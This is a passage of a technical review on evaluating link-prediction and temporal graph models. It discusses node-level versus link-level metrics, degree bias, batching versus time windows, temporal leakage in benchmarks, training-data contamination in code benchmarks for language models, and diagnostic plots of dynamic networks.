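| DeepWalk | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Resource Allocation (no embedding) | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

BoostNE has the second-highest AUC of the 15 methods, but its top-10 lists contain almost no true links. DeepWalk is much more useful to a typical researcher, even though its AUC is 0.09 lower. For every method, at least 40 percent of researchers had a VCMPR@20 below 0.3, even though a list of 20 names is generous when the average researcher has 9 co-authors.

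Resource Allocation, which adds up shared co-authors and gives less weight to those with many links, matches HOP-Rec on VCMPR@10 despite a much lower AUC. It gives every pair without a shared co-author a score of 0. If almost no random negatives have a shared co-author, its AUC is about ½ + p/2 by the EdgeBank formula, where p is the share of true links that have one. Its AUC of 0.83 gives a p of 0.66, close to its Hits@50 of 0.65. The remaining third of the true links are tied with the negatives at 0. HOP-Rec seems to get its higher AUC by ranking these distant pairs better, but rarely high enough to reach anyone's top 10.

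The results varied widely between networks. The best average VCMPR@10 was 0.70 on DBLP, another co-author network, and 0.27 on BlogCatalog, a network of bloggers. These figures come from the tables in the authors' manuscript. The manuscript's text and captions contain lower figures, such as a best score of 0.56 on DBLP.

Average VCMPR weights every node equally, whereas AUC weights every link equally. Mean reciprocal rank on a dynamic graph has the same bias towards busy nodes as AUC, because a node with 1,000 test events counts 1,000 times as much as a node with one. Averaging the reciprocal ranks within each node, and then across nodes, would remove this bias.

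### How high a node's score can go

A VCMPR as low as 0.26 is sometimes the best any method could achieve. Menand and Seshadhri also tested an artificial network of 10,000 nodes in groups of 50, where each pair within a group had a 30 percent chance of a link. The best methods had an AUC of 0.99 and an average VCMPR@10 of 0.26. Menand and Seshadhri present the gap as evidence that high AUCs hide inaccurate predictions.

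However, a model given the exact groups would get almost the same score, so the methods had learned essentially everything there was to learn. Each node has about 15 links, of which the test holds back a fifth, or 3. Removing the 12 training links from the 49 other members of the group leaves 37 candidates. The 3 correct ones can't be distinguished from the other 34 because links within a group are random. A list of 10 candidates will therefore contain, on average, 10/37 of the held-out links, or 27 percent.

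Real networks also limit the score a model can reach, but the limit is unknown. A low VCMPR means that a person's list contains few correct names, which is what matters to that person. It doesn't measure how much a better model could improve the list, so comparing methods on the same network is more informative than comparing a single score with the maximum of 1.

### The theorem on low-dimensional embeddings

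Menand and Seshadhri blame part of the problem on the small number of dimensions, and they support this with a theorem. The theorem uses a total for each node, which is the sum of the absolute values of its dot products with all other nodes. A pair of nodes is *significant* if its dot product is at least a fraction ε of each node's total.

The theorem has two conditions. A network of n nodes must have at least δn significant pairs, where δ is a fixed fraction, and the longest vector must be at most nᶜ times as long as the shortest, for some constant c. The embedding then needs a number of dimensions that grows almost in proportion to n. The proof gives a minimum of:

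n × ε⁴δ² ÷ (4c⁴ × (log₂ n)⁴)

So with 128 dimensions, the share of nodes that can have even one partner that stands out this way must shrink towards zero as the network grows.

The theorem concerns very large networks and gives only a weak lower bound at ordinary sizes. Suppose ε is 0.1, there are half as many significant pairs as nodes, and all vectors have nearly the same length, so the logarithm drops out. The minimum for the 235,000 researchers in ogbl-collab is then less than 2 dimensions, so the theorem doesn't rule out success with 128 dimensions.

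The theorem also concerns a pair's share of the total score rather than its rank. An example in the paper, used there to make a point about AUC, shows the difference. In a network of triangles joined by a few extra links, the three nodes of each triangle share one random vector of length 1. Two nodes in the same triangle have a dot product of 1, the highest possible value, so they rank at the top of each other's lists. But in a large network they are not significant, because the small dot products with thousands of other nodes add up to far more than 1. An embedding can therefore fail the theorem's test and still rank most true links first.

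Low dimension also cannot fully explain low scores in practice, since Resource Allocation uses no embedding and does no better than HOP-Rec on ogbl-collab. Menand and Seshadhri did find direct evidence of crowding on BlogCatalog, where most nodes had a lower average dot product with their true partners than with the 50 highest-scoring wrong ones. They suggest looking for alternatives to the dot product for scoring pairs.

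### The advantage of popular nodes

Standard tests also reward models for recognising popular nodes. A node's *degree* is its number of links. If evaluators sample true links at random, a node with 100 links is 100 times as likely to appear as a node with one. If they then build negatives from randomly chosen nodes, popular and obscure nodes are equally likely to appear among the negatives. High degree alone is therefore a good clue that a pair is a positive.

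Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues measured the effect with 26 methods on 90 networks in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (2024). Preferential attachment, which uses only node degrees, had an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th. They also derived its expected AUC for networks in which the logarithm of degree is normally distributed and the degrees of linked nodes are independent. Their integral simplifies to Φ(σ), the share of a standard normal distribution below σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the log-degrees. The expected AUC is 0.84 when σ is 1 and 0.98 when σ is 2.

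To correct this, they drew the nodes for the negatives from a list in which each node appears once for every link it has. Preferential attachment fell to an AUC of 0.54 and last place. GCN, a graph neural network, rose from 14th to 2nd, and DeepWalk rose from 21st to 7th. The new rankings agreed better than the old ones with rankings by VCMPR@50, especially at the top. (The paper's supplement misprints the VCMPR denominator as the larger of the two numbers. It should be the smaller, as in the formula above.)

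In many networks, popular nodes gain more new links, and a model that predicts this is right. Degree-matched negatives remove the credit for that prediction, so the corrected AUC measures how well a model predicts links beyond the effect of popularity, not how well it would perform in use. Aiyappa and colleagues also prefer the corrected AUC because a recommender that learns to favour popular nodes will make them more popular still.

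### Nodes and edges with little history

In a dynamic graph, a node's degree changes as events arrive, so the same node can be a hard case in March and an easy one in June. Romero and colleagues (2023) studied this by training TGN on Wikipedia edits from the Temporal Graph Benchmark and ranking each true edit among negatives. They plotted each edit's rank against the number of earlier events involving the page, and separately against the number involving the same editor and page.

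On average, the true edit ranked worse when the page or the pair had little or no history. The researchers suggest that a model needs some "warm-up" events before it can predict a node well, which is plausible because TGN builds its summary of a node from past events.

The two plots are not independent evidence, though, because every event on a new page is also the editor's first contact with that page. To find out whether new pages are hard in themselves, an evaluator would have to compare first contacts on new pages with first contacts on established ones. The result also comes from one model on one network, and the paper shows it as scatter plots without giving the size of the difference.

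If the pattern holds elsewhere, it affects newcomers, the people a recommender most needs to help. They have few events, so they barely affect an average over events, and their recommendation lists are probably the worst.

### The case for AUC

Even so, two large studies from 2024 recommend AUC. In *Quantifying discriminability of evaluation metrics in link prediction for real networks*, Wan, Bi and colleagues (2024) tested how well eight metrics detect a real difference in quality, using 20 algorithms and 131 networks from fields ranging from biology to transport. They held back a tenth of each network's links for testing and trained each algorithm on various fractions of the rest, assuming that an algorithm does better with more links to learn from. A good metric should almost always give a higher score to the version trained on more links, whatever the random split.

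AUC and the H-measure were the best at this. The H-measure is a variant of AUC that applies the same relative weighting of the two kinds of error to every model. NDCG, which gives more credit to true links near the top of the list, came third. Precision, which depends only on the top of the list, was among the weakest. The order was much the same in all six fields the networks came from.

This is an advantage because a metric that varies more between random splits than between good and bad models is useless for choosing between those models. Top-10 measures can have this problem when most nodes have no correct names in their lists.

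But AUC is sensitive because it counts improvements anywhere in the ranking, including at ranks no user will see. Suppose a new model moves Ann's fourth contact from rank 1,000 to rank 500 and changes nothing else. Her AUC rises from 0.973 to 0.986, but the change doesn't help her because her top 10 stays the same. If the model instead moves her second contact from rank 11 to rank 10, her AUC rises by only 0.000025, while her VCMPR@10 doubles from 0.25 to 0.50.

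The experiment also compared each algorithm only with weaker versions of itself. More training links probably improve the top of the ranking along with the rest, but differences between algorithms need not follow this pattern. On ogbl-collab, AUC clearly separates BoostNE from DeepWalk but gives the higher score to the one whose lists are nearly useless. Wan and colleagues did not include VCMPR or any other node-level measure among their eight metrics, so their study can't show how well such a measure would have done.

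A 2024 study from the same group, Bi, Jiao and colleagues' *Inconsistency among evaluation metrics in link prediction*, gives AUC a more limited role. The researchers ranked 25 algorithms on 340 networks and found that most metrics produced substantially different rankings. Only NDCG and two metrics based on precision produced closely matching rankings, with an average correlation of 0.94. The researchers advise reporting AUC together with one of those three. When an application has a natural cutoff, such as a shop that shows each customer eight products, they also suggest reporting precision at that cutoff.

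Some researchers now report a node-level score as well. For example, *Hyperbolic Graph Embedders for Link Prediction and Topology Reconstruction* (2026) gives VCMPR@10 alongside precision over one list of all pairs.

A node-level score can be the wrong measure for a laboratory that is looking for unknown drug interactions and wants the most promising pairs overall, whichever drugs they involve. On a network of 4,270 drugs with an average of 625 known interactions each, HOP-Rec had an average VCMPR@50 of 0.90 but a Hits@20 of 0.00. It produced a good list for nearly every drug, yet almost none of the true interactions scored above the strongest false ones. If the laboratory could test only 20 pairs, the 0.90 would be very misleading.

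## Differences between time periods

A benchmark score usually averages over time as well as over nodes and edges. For example, researchers often test recommender systems on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. An error figure for one version of it is an average over ten years of ratings. Beel (2017), in *It's Time to Consider 'Time' when Evaluating Recommender-System Algorithms*, proposed calculating every metric by week or month and plotting the results.

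The proposal uses two invented recommenders as an illustration. Over twelve months, B scores 0.67 and A scores 0.48, so B looks better on the single score. But A's monthly score rises from 0.14 to 0.90, while B's falls from 0.83 to 0.53. A is ahead from month nine, and if the trends continue, it is the better choice for month thirteen.

Beel conceded that such reversals were rare in the evidence then available. An earlier study had plotted the scores of several algorithms over 20 months of MovieLens ratings. The scores often varied, but in only a few cases by enough to change which algorithm performed best. Beel therefore asked researchers to find out how often the problem arises before they design new metrics for it.

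In 2015, Yang and colleagues kept the training data fixed and split the test period into five slices of equal length, such as single years of the co-authorship network DBLP. They expected predictions to get worse with each slice, because a node's tendency to form new links fades over time. The area under the precision-recall curve fell steadily, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) went up and down, which they took as evidence that AUC is deceptive.

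That conclusion is too strong, because the precision-recall area, unlike AUC, depends on how rare the positives are. If fewer of the same candidate pairs form links in year five than in year one, the area falls even if the model ranks the pairs equally well. When the researchers instead added the years together one at a time, the area rose with each added year even though the model had not improved, because the candidates stayed the same while the number of true links grew. AUC went up and down across the five separate slices, so the ranking may not have steadily worsened.

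### Why a score changes

A score can change over time for at least five reasons, and each needs a different comparison to detect it:

| Cause | Example | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model ages | A spam filter trained in January misses tricks that spammers invent in June | Score a newly trained model on the same month |
| The data change | A shop gains many first-time customers, who are harder to predict | Give each type of customer the same weight in every month |
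| History accumulates | A recommender has ten ratings per user instead of one | Compare users with the same number of ratings |
| Activity is seasonal | Students send fewer messages during a holiday | Compare with the same weeks a year earlier |
| The test gets harder | Later contests set harder problems | Score a fixed baseline on the same months |

A recommender's performance can change greatly over time. Mendeley, a service for managing research papers, reported that the precision of its recommendations rose from 0.025 at launch to 0.4 six months later. Beel links such changes to growing numbers of users, items and ratings. If someone compared a new recommender's first month with an old one's seventh, the difference in precision might come almost entirely from this growth.

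The most widely useful check is to score something else in the same window for comparison. Özdemir, Gastinger and colleagues (2026) did this under ideal conditions in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting under Distribution Shifts*. A temporal knowledge graph is a dynamic graph whose events also have a type, so each event is a dated fact, such as one country signing a treaty with another. The researchers generated artificial graphs with 2,500 nodes, 16 relation types and 100 time steps, and tested seven forecasting methods on the last 15 steps. They made one version of each graph in which the rule that produced the facts stayed the same, and another in which it changed at step 67. The training data for the second version therefore included only three steps from after the change.

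Because they had written the rule, they could also score an *oracle*, which ranks candidates by their true probabilities but doesn't know which facts the generator went on to draw. Its score estimates how well any method could do on that test. A method can still beat it slightly by luck, as one simple baseline did. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks, in percent, for some of the methods:

| Rule behind the facts | Method | Rule unchanged | Rule changed | Share of the oracle's score |
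|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past facts tend to recur | Oracle | 20.25 | 16.70 | |
| | CognTKE | 20.23 | 16.53 | 99.9 → 98.9 |
| | TLogic | 18.95 | 12.94 | 93.6 → 77.5 |
| Nodes link within groups | Oracle | 27.37 | 27.27 | |
| | DiMNet | 23.99 | 12.97 | 87.7 → 47.6 |
| | CognTKE | 21.55 | 16.02 | 78.7 → 58.8 |
| Facts follow a repeating cycle | Oracle | 8.30 | 5.83 | |
| | CognTKE | 8.24 | 5.36 | 99.3 → 92.0 |
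| | EdgeBank | 7.04 | 3.19 | 84.7 → 54.8 |

On recurring facts, CognTKE's score fell 18 percent after the change. The oracle's score also fell almost 18 percent, because the change had removed half of the history that made facts recur and so left less to predict. CognTKE's drop therefore doesn't show that it failed to adapt. TLogic's score fell far more than the oracle's, so the lost history explains only part of its drop.

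When the researchers reorganised half of the group structure, the oracle's score barely changed, so the drop in the methods' scores was almost entirely due to the methods themselves. Of the seven methods, DiMNet scored best while the groups were stable, and CognTKE scored best after the change. The researchers suggest that DiMNet did worse after the change because it models each node's stable characteristics separately, which helps only while those characteristics stay stable.

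In the cyclical graph, the generator draws facts uniformly from all possible ones at one step in every four. Even the oracle can only guess at that step, so a low score there is not a fault in the method. Özdemir and colleagues could tell these seasonal dips from real failures because they plotted the oracle's score alongside the methods' scores at every step.

Real data have no oracle, so evaluators have to use a simple baseline, which can mislead. EdgeBank, adapted here to store the type of each fact, would have been a good substitute for the oracle in the first two graphs. Its score was 17 percent lower after the change in the recurring facts, much like the oracle's, and it stayed flat when the groups changed. But in the cyclical graph, EdgeBank's score fell by 55 percent and the oracle's by 30 percent. CognTKE went from 1.2 to 1.7 times EdgeBank's score, so a comparison with EdgeBank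 alone would suggest that it performed better after the change, although it had fallen further behind the oracle. Using several baselines that work in different ways reduces this risk.

### Equal durations or equal numbers of events

Before comparing periods, evaluators have to decide how to divide the timeline. They usually use batches with equal numbers of events, but they can also use windows of equal duration, such as days, which contain different numbers of events.

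Suppose a company sends 9,000 e-mails in a busy week and 1,000 in a quiet one, and a model is scored on batches of 200. The busy week fills 45 batches and the quiet week 5. If the model has an AUC of 0.9 on every busy-week batch and 0.6 on every quiet-week batch, its average is 0.87 over batches but 0.75 over weeks. The average over batches is more useful for a program that suggests recipients, because people send most messages in busy weeks, while the average over weeks is more useful for a security system that has to work every week.

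Lampert, Blöcker and Scholtes (2026), in *From Link Prediction to Forecasting*, found an extreme case in the Enron e-mails. The test period is divided into about 94 batches of 200 events. The second half of the period, 117 days, fills only 5 batches, and a single batch can cover as many as 73 days. Earlier in the test, 1,705 events with the same timestamp take up 9 batches, so one second of e-mail counts for almost twice as much as the last 117 days.

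Batches also interfere with the order of events. Models usually process all the events in a batch at once, so the first event can't help predict the last, even if a day separates them. A batch boundary can divide events that share a timestamp. A model that updates its memory after each batch can then use some of these events to predict the others.

To measure how much information about time the batches preserve, Lampert and colleagues use *normalised mutual information*, or NMI:

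NMI = I(time, batch) ÷ ½[H(time) + H(batch)]

H is the entropy of a quantity, which measures its uncertainty, and I is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. NMI is 1 if timestamps and batch numbers determine each other, and 0 if batch numbers contain no information about time. In the researchers' example, six events happen at times 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 5. Batches of two put times 1 and 2 in the first batch, 2 and 4 in the second, and 5 and 5 in the third, which gives an NMI of 0.715. Windows one unit long keep simultaneous events together and separate all others, so their NMI is 1.

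Even with the best batch size, NMI was only 0.83 on votes in the Canadian parliament and 0.90 on Enron, while windows reached an NMI of 1 on all 14 networks. This comparison favors windows, because they reach 1 only when they are short enough to separate every timestamp. A window of an hour or a day also loses the order of the events inside it, but the evaluator chooses how much order to lose, and that amount doesn't depend on how busy the network is.

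The choice between batches and time windows has a large effect on some scores. The researchers trained eight neural models with ordinary batches, then scored them and EdgeBank twice, once on batches of 200 events and once on time windows. They set the windows to hold about 200 events on average wherever the network had precise timestamps. On Wikipedia and Reddit, where activity is fairly even, AUC changed by less than 1 percent. On Enron, eight of the nine methods scored higher with windows, by up to 17.5 percent. On the student messages, the changes ranged from a fall of 7 percent to a rise of 17 percent.

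Some of the largest falls were on votes in the United Nations, where all events from one year have the same date. An average year has about 14,000 events, enough for about 70 batches, so a model with a memory can learn from the first batches how countries voted in the rest of that year. With one window per year, the three models with a memory (JODIE, DyRep and TGN) lost 27 to 28 percent of their AUC and ended between 0.51 and 0.54, barely better than guessing. JODIE had led DyGFormer by about 0.74 to 0.63 but now trailed it by 0.54 to 0.65. When the researchers shuffled the events that shared a date, the memory models' scores fell in batches but not in windows, which confirms that these models had been using information from the period they were supposed to predict.

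Changing the batch size alone also changes the results. Increasing it from 200 to 800 lowered DyRep's AUC by 7.7 percent on Enron and TGN's by 8.7 percent on a network of US senators who sponsored the same bills. Scores for neural models without a memory changed by less than 1 percent on average. Published scores for models with a memory are therefore hard to compare if the papers used different batch sizes.

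Lampert and colleagues recommend first choosing a time window that suits the application, then checking that it suits the data and the available computing power. They chose 24 hours for Enron because about 90 percent of e-mail replies arrive within a day. They also chose 24 hours for LastFM, so the task is to predict what people will listen to the next day. The window should be short enough to show the variation that matters. On the online-course data, most models are unreliable in the quiet part of each day, and a 24-hour window would hide this.

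With windows chosen this way, the best model changed on LastFM and on Myket, a record of people installing phone apps. These changes are weak evidence, much less convincing than the reversal on the United Nations votes, because each new leader's margin was smaller than the standard deviation of the old leader's score across training runs. On LastFM, DyGFormer overtook TGN by 0.789 to 0.786, and TGN's standard deviation was 0.029. On Myket, JODIE overtook DyRep by 0.645 to 0.627, and DyRep's standard deviation was 0.031.

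### Information from the future

The United Nations votes are an example of *temporal leakage*, where a model gets information it would not have at the time of the prediction. In *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious kind in the Temporal Graph Benchmark. They audited a task in which a model predicts how a node's future activity will be divided, such as what share of a person's listening will go to each music genre. The correct answer, or label, is the actual division. After scoring a prediction, the benchmark gives the label to the model as input for later predictions. Simple methods that reuse old labels had often beaten neural networks on this task.

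The audit distinguishes two times for each label. The *query time* is when the model has to predict the label. The *availability time* is when all the events the label summarises have happened, which is the earliest a fair test can release it. For three of the four datasets, the documentation described each label as a summary of the following week. The researchers compared the labels with the events on nearby days and found that each label summarised a single day, about five days after the query time. The benchmark still released each label immediately after scoring.

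Suppose a model predicts the label for 6 March at the start of 1 March, and the benchmark then releases that label. At the start of 2 March, the model has to predict the label for 7 March and already has the answer for 6 March, so a forecast about five days ahead has become a forecast one day ahead.

When the researchers held each label back until its availability time, methods that used past labels scored 3 to 17 percent lower on these three datasets, while methods that used only events scored essentially the same. The table shows results for the cryptocurrency dataset, scored by NDCG on the top ten candidates. Ranks are out of eight methods, and tied methods share a rank.

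| Method | Input | Original score | Score without leakage | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVIS, label version | Past labels | 0.513 | 0.439 | 1 → 7 |
| Moving average | Past labels | 0.508 | 0.451 | 4 → 2 |
| Repeat the last label | Past labels | 0.430 | 0.362 | 8 → 8 |
| NAVIS, event version | Events | 0.444 | 0.444 | 7 → 5 |
| Blend of simple statistics | Both | 0.513 | 0.454 | 1 → 1 |

NAVIS was the leading learned method before the audit, and its label version had beaten its event version on all three datasets. Without leakage, the event version won on all three, so a developer who followed the leaderboard would have picked the worse version for each dataset. On two of them, the event version won by only 0.003 and 0.005.

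The fourth dataset, on trade between countries, has the same fault as the United Nations votes. All of a year's trade has the same date, and the benchmark gives it to the model before the model predicts how that year's trade was divided. A method that only adds up the trade scored a perfect 1.000, but it scored 0.855 when the researchers restricted it to earlier years. TGN gained only about 0.006 from the same leak, so the leak also distorted comparisons between methods.

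A chart of daily scores would probably not have revealed the early labels, because the models had the same advantage throughout the test. Wang and colleagues found the problem by checking when each input became available. Their evidence for the leak is stronger than their evidence for the corrected ranking, because NAVIS was the only learned method they retested. They also kept the settings its developers had chosen under the leaky test, which may make its corrected scores slightly too low.

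### Sorting test cases by release date

Language models can also have information that a fair test would withhold. If a programming problem and its solution were online when developers collected a model's training data, the model may recall the answer instead of solving the problem. To check for this, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collected problems from programming contests and recorded the date of each contest. A model can't have trained on a problem that appeared after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data end.

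GPT-4o did much worse on LeetCode problems released from November 2023 onwards, around its stated training cutoff. A DeepSeek model did much worse on problems released after August 2023, shortly before the model's own release. The researchers concluded that both models had probably been trained on the older problems, so they compared models only on newer ones.

Such a fall can have causes other than memorisation. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five leading models forecasting questions about events whose outcomes came after the models' training cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. A model's knowledge is most current just after its cutoff and then goes out of date. In a simple comparison of scores before and after the cutoff, this ageing looks the same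 as memorisation.

For LiveCodeBench, which had grown to 1,055 problems, they therefore used other models as a baseline:

estimated effect = (model's score before its cutoff − score after) − (baseline's score before that date − score after)

The baseline models had training cutoffs later than the date of every problem, so a fall in their scores at a tested model's cutoff would reflect harder problems. After correcting for difficulty in this way, the share of problems solved still fell by 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at its own cutoff. Neither model had a statistically clear fall at any of the five other dates tested.

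Four models with cutoffs later in 2024 showed no clear sign of memorisation at those dates. One of them, GPT-5, had an estimate of −11.9 points because the baseline models had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems. Zhang and Stadie treat this as a failure of the baseline and draw no conclusion about GPT-5. The EdgeBank baseline had the same weakness in the cyclical graph, where the change affected it differently from the methods.

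The absence of a fall in scores doesn't prove that a test is uncontaminated either. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems while keeping the same solutions valid. The falls for GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared, although their training data had not changed. Rewording may make memorised answers harder to recall, in which case part of this change would be a real improvement in the test.

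*Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a benchmark for code search, tested two models on original and reworded contest problems and compared their scores separately for problems released before and after 4 January 2025. Both models have a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Rewording lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score somewhat more on the older problems than on the newer ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made almost no difference on the newer problems. The paper attributes this to Claude's knowledge cutoff, but Claude's training data ran until July 2025, so it may have seen some of the newer problems.

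A safer approach is to use only problems newer than every model in the comparison. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses contest problems dated after 2 March 2026, which is 30 days after the latest training cutoff among its models. Its researchers fixed a list of cutoffs before running any scored tests. Asking the models for their cutoffs would have been unreliable, since a DeepSeek model gave three different dates when asked repeatedly.

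Keeping only results on problems newer than a model's release makes most of the data unusable. When *CurveShift* (2026) filtered LiveCodeBench this way, about 15 percent of the results remained, for 39 models. Each model's score then came from a different range of dates, so older and newer models may have been tested on different mixes of easy and hard problems. A fair ranking would need a single range of dates later than every model's cutoff, which would leave even fewer problems.

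## Plots that show where and when a model fails

A chart of monthly scores shows when a model did badly, but not which nodes or edges were involved. Several plots of dynamic graphs can show both. Some need only the recorded events, so evaluators can draw them before training a model. Others also need the model's score for each event and its negative samples.

### The Birth-Death diagram

In 2024, Romero and colleagues introduced the *Birth-Death diagram*, which shows how a cutoff time divides a network. Each point is an edge, with the time of its last event (its death) on the horizontal axis and the time of its first event (its birth) on the vertical axis. An edge's last event can't come before its first, so every point lies on or below the diagonal. Points on the diagonal are edges whose events all happened at nearly the same time, and points further below it are edges that lasted longer.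 A second diagram plots nodes in the same way.

A vertical and a horizontal line at the cutoff time separate the three categories that the sampling rules use. Historical edges lie to the left of the vertical line, Inductive edges lie on or above the horizontal line, and Overlap edges fill the rectangle at the lower right.

Gaps and clusters in the diagram give clues about the task. In a record of 180 high-school students who met face to face over nine days, the points form squares, one for each combination of a first day and a last day. Romero and colleagues conclude that a model may need to represent time carefully to do well on such data. The diagram of student messages (UCI) has an empty stripe for the holiday break, just before the cutoff.

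In networks that join people to items, the two kinds of node can behave differently, so the researchers also plotted them separately. In the online-course data (MOOC), every course item was still in use after the cutoff, so all 4,732 Historical nodes must be students. The Historical Destination rule therefore has no course items to draw.

The diagram uses only the first and last event of each edge. Two people who wrote to each other every day from January to June appear at the same point as two people who wrote once in January and once in June. The diagram also contains no predictions, so it can suggest where a model may fail but can't show whether it did.

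### The Surprise Index

Every edge in the test period is either Inductive or Overlap. The *Surprise Index* is the Inductive share:

Surprise Index = Inductive ÷ (Inductive + Overlap)

For the student messages, this is 2,570 ÷ (2,570 + 657), or 0.796. About four in five of the pairs who wrote to each other in the test period had never done so before it. For votes in the United Nations, the index is 446 ÷ (446 + 26,583), or 0.017. The table compares these figures with an earlier edge index from Poursafaei and colleagues:

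| Network | Overlap edges | Inductive edges | Edge index | Node index | Edge index, Poursafaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student messages (UCI) | 657 | 2,570 | 0.796 | 0.196 | 0.56 |
| Wikipedia | 2,046 | 2,544 | 0.554 | 0.257 | 0.42 |
| Enron e-mail | 724 | 487 | 0.402 | 0.021 | 0.27 |
| US Senate | 5,857 | 1,682 | 0.223 | 0.106 | 0.45 |
| United Nations votes | 26,583 | 446 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.01 |

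The two papers define the edge index in the same way but report different values, so they must have counted edges or split the data differently. The US Senate network has a lower index than Wikipedia in one paper and a slightly higher one in the other, so the indices are comparable only within a paper.

The index is only a rough measure of difficulty, although Romero and colleagues present it as one. It counts edges rather than events. In the student message data, 80 percent of the pairs are new, but their first messages make up only about 29 percent of the test messages. A low index also doesn't guarantee an easy test. Almost every pair in the United Nations data had voted together before, yet three neural models with a memory did barely better than guessing when evaluators scored them one year at a time.

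### Why a longer test period can lower the index

Moving the cutoff earlier makes the test period longer, which might seem certain to raise the share of new edges. But the move changes the categories in two ways. Some Overlap edges become Inductive, because their first event now falls in the test period. Some Historical edges become Overlap, because their last event now does. (A Historical edge whose whole life falls in the added stretch becomes Inductive.)

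Suppose a test period has 40 Inductive and 60 Overlap edges, so the index is 0.40. Moving the cutoff earlier turns 10 Overlap edges into Inductive ones and 60 Historical edges into Overlap ones. The test period now has 50 Inductive and 110 Overlap edges, and the index falls to 0.31.

This happened in two of the networks that Romero and colleagues studied. When they raised the test share from 30 to 40 percent of events, the edge index fell for both Enron and the Canadian parliament. The parliament's edge index had risen from 0.15 to about 0.78 as the test share went from 10 to 30 percent. A modest change in the split had thus produced a very different task. All of the parliament's events from one year have the same date, so the cutoff can only move by whole years.

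The node index and the edge index can also change by different amounts. Romero and colleagues illustrate this with four people who all interact with one another before and after the cutoff, which gives four Overlap nodes and six Overlap edges. A fifth person then arrives and interacts with only one of them, so the node index is 1/5 and the edge index is 1/7. (The preprint gives 1/10 for the edge index, but there are only seven edges.) If the newcomer had interacted with all four, the edge index would have been 4/10, twice the node index.

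A newcomer always brings at least one new edge, but the example shows that the edge index can still be the lower of the two. In all 13 networks studied, it was higher. New pairs among people already in the network are therefore much more common in these tests than new people. On Enron, only 3 of the 141 people active in the test period were new, but 487 of the 1,211 pairs were new.

### Activity plots

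An *activity plot* shows every event. Time runs along the horizontal axis, and each node or edge has its own row. In their 2023 paper, Romero and colleagues sorted the rows by first event and broke ties by last event. Each event appears as one dot when the rows are edges and as two when the rows are nodes, one in the sender's row and one in the receiver's. An edge with regular events over a long period appears as an evenly dotted line, and a long period without events appears as a gap.

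The color of the dots can show any property of the events. In the high-school data, Romero and colleagues colored contacts green if the students were in the same class and red if not. The red dots were more common around 10 am, from noon to 2 pm and at 4 pm, when the students had breaks.

One study ranked each true Wikipedia edit against about 1,000 negatives, then plotted only the edits ranked worse than 200, colored by rank. Failures were typical near the start of a row, before the page or the user-page pair had its "warm-up" events.

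Leaving out the successful predictions makes the plot easier to read but hides the failure rate. A page with 50 failures looks worse than a page with 5, even if the first had 5,000 edits and the second had 6. Drawing the successful predictions in pale gray would help, as would printing each row's failure rate beside it.

The edge version is close to an earlier design, the Temporal Edge Traffic plot, in which Poursafaei and colleagues colored edges by whether they appeared in the training period, the test period or both. They also proposed a simpler bar chart, the Temporal Edge Appearance plot, which divides the edges at each time step into new and repeated ones. (The abbreviation "TEA" can mean either this bar chart or Romero and colleagues' Temporal Edge Activity plot.)

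The bar chart can make different networks look alike. On average, new edges made up 7 percent of the edges at each time step in a network of trade between countries, and 11 percent in a record of contacts in a student dormitory. But 87 percent of the trade network's training edges reappeared in the test period, compared with 51 percent of the dormitory's. The row-by-row plot shows this difference because edges that stop appearing have rows that end early.

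### Which candidate scores highest

Rank doesn't show which kind of negative outscored the true event, so Romero and colleagues compared the true event with a Historical negative and an Inductive negative for each prediction, and colored the dot by which of the three scored highest. They made these plots for TGN, separately for edge and destination negatives.

TGN easily rejected Inductive Edge negatives during the training period but made more mistakes with them during the test period. It sometimes scored Inductive Destination negatives above the true event even during the training period, before those nodes had any events. Romero and colleagues see this as another sign that the model needs warm-up events, and it fits their suspicion that TGN scores new nodes too high.

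The winner's color doesn't show the margin, so a negative that wins by 0.51 to 0.50 looks the same as one that wins by 0.99 to 0.01. How often the true event ranks first also depends on the number of negatives. With two negatives, a model that guessed at random would put the true event first a third of the time, and each added kind of negative would lower that share.

### Average rank over time

The 2024 paper by Romero and colleagues uses lines instead of dots. For each true event, the evaluator samples one negative of each kind, scores all the candidates with the same model and ranks them, with 1 as the best. The evaluator then divides the record into 50 periods of equal length and averages the ranks for each kind of candidate in each period. The plot has one line for the true events and one for each kind of negative.

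The paper works through a period with four true events and two kinds of negative:

| Candidate | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True event | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| First kind of negative | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Second kind of negative | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.25 |

The true events have an average rank of 7/4, which the preprint misprints as 9/4. The ranks for each event are 1, 2 and 3, so the three average ranks must add up to 6, but with 9/4 they would add up to 6.5.

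When one line goes down, at least one other has to go up, because the total is fixed. So a true event's average rank can get worse because one kind of negative became more plausible, even if the model's scores for true events stayed the same.

### The change after the cutoff

Romero and colleagues drew these plots for TGN, DyRep and EdgeBank on the student messages and LastFM. One set of plots used the three edge rules and another used the three destination rules, so each true event was compared with three negatives.

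The kinds of negatives that misled the models changed around the cutoff. During the training period, the models ranked Inductive negatives worse and worse, while Historical and Overlap negatives moved closer in rank to the true events. After the cutoff, Inductive negatives began to move closer too, and the other two kinds generally moved further away, in some cases starting shortly before the cutoff. With the edge rules, the rank of the true events got worse over the record for every method on both networks.

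On the student messages, EdgeBank tended to rank the true events below the Historical and Overlap edges shortly after the cutoff. Later in the test, it ranked the Inductive edges similarly to the other negatives.

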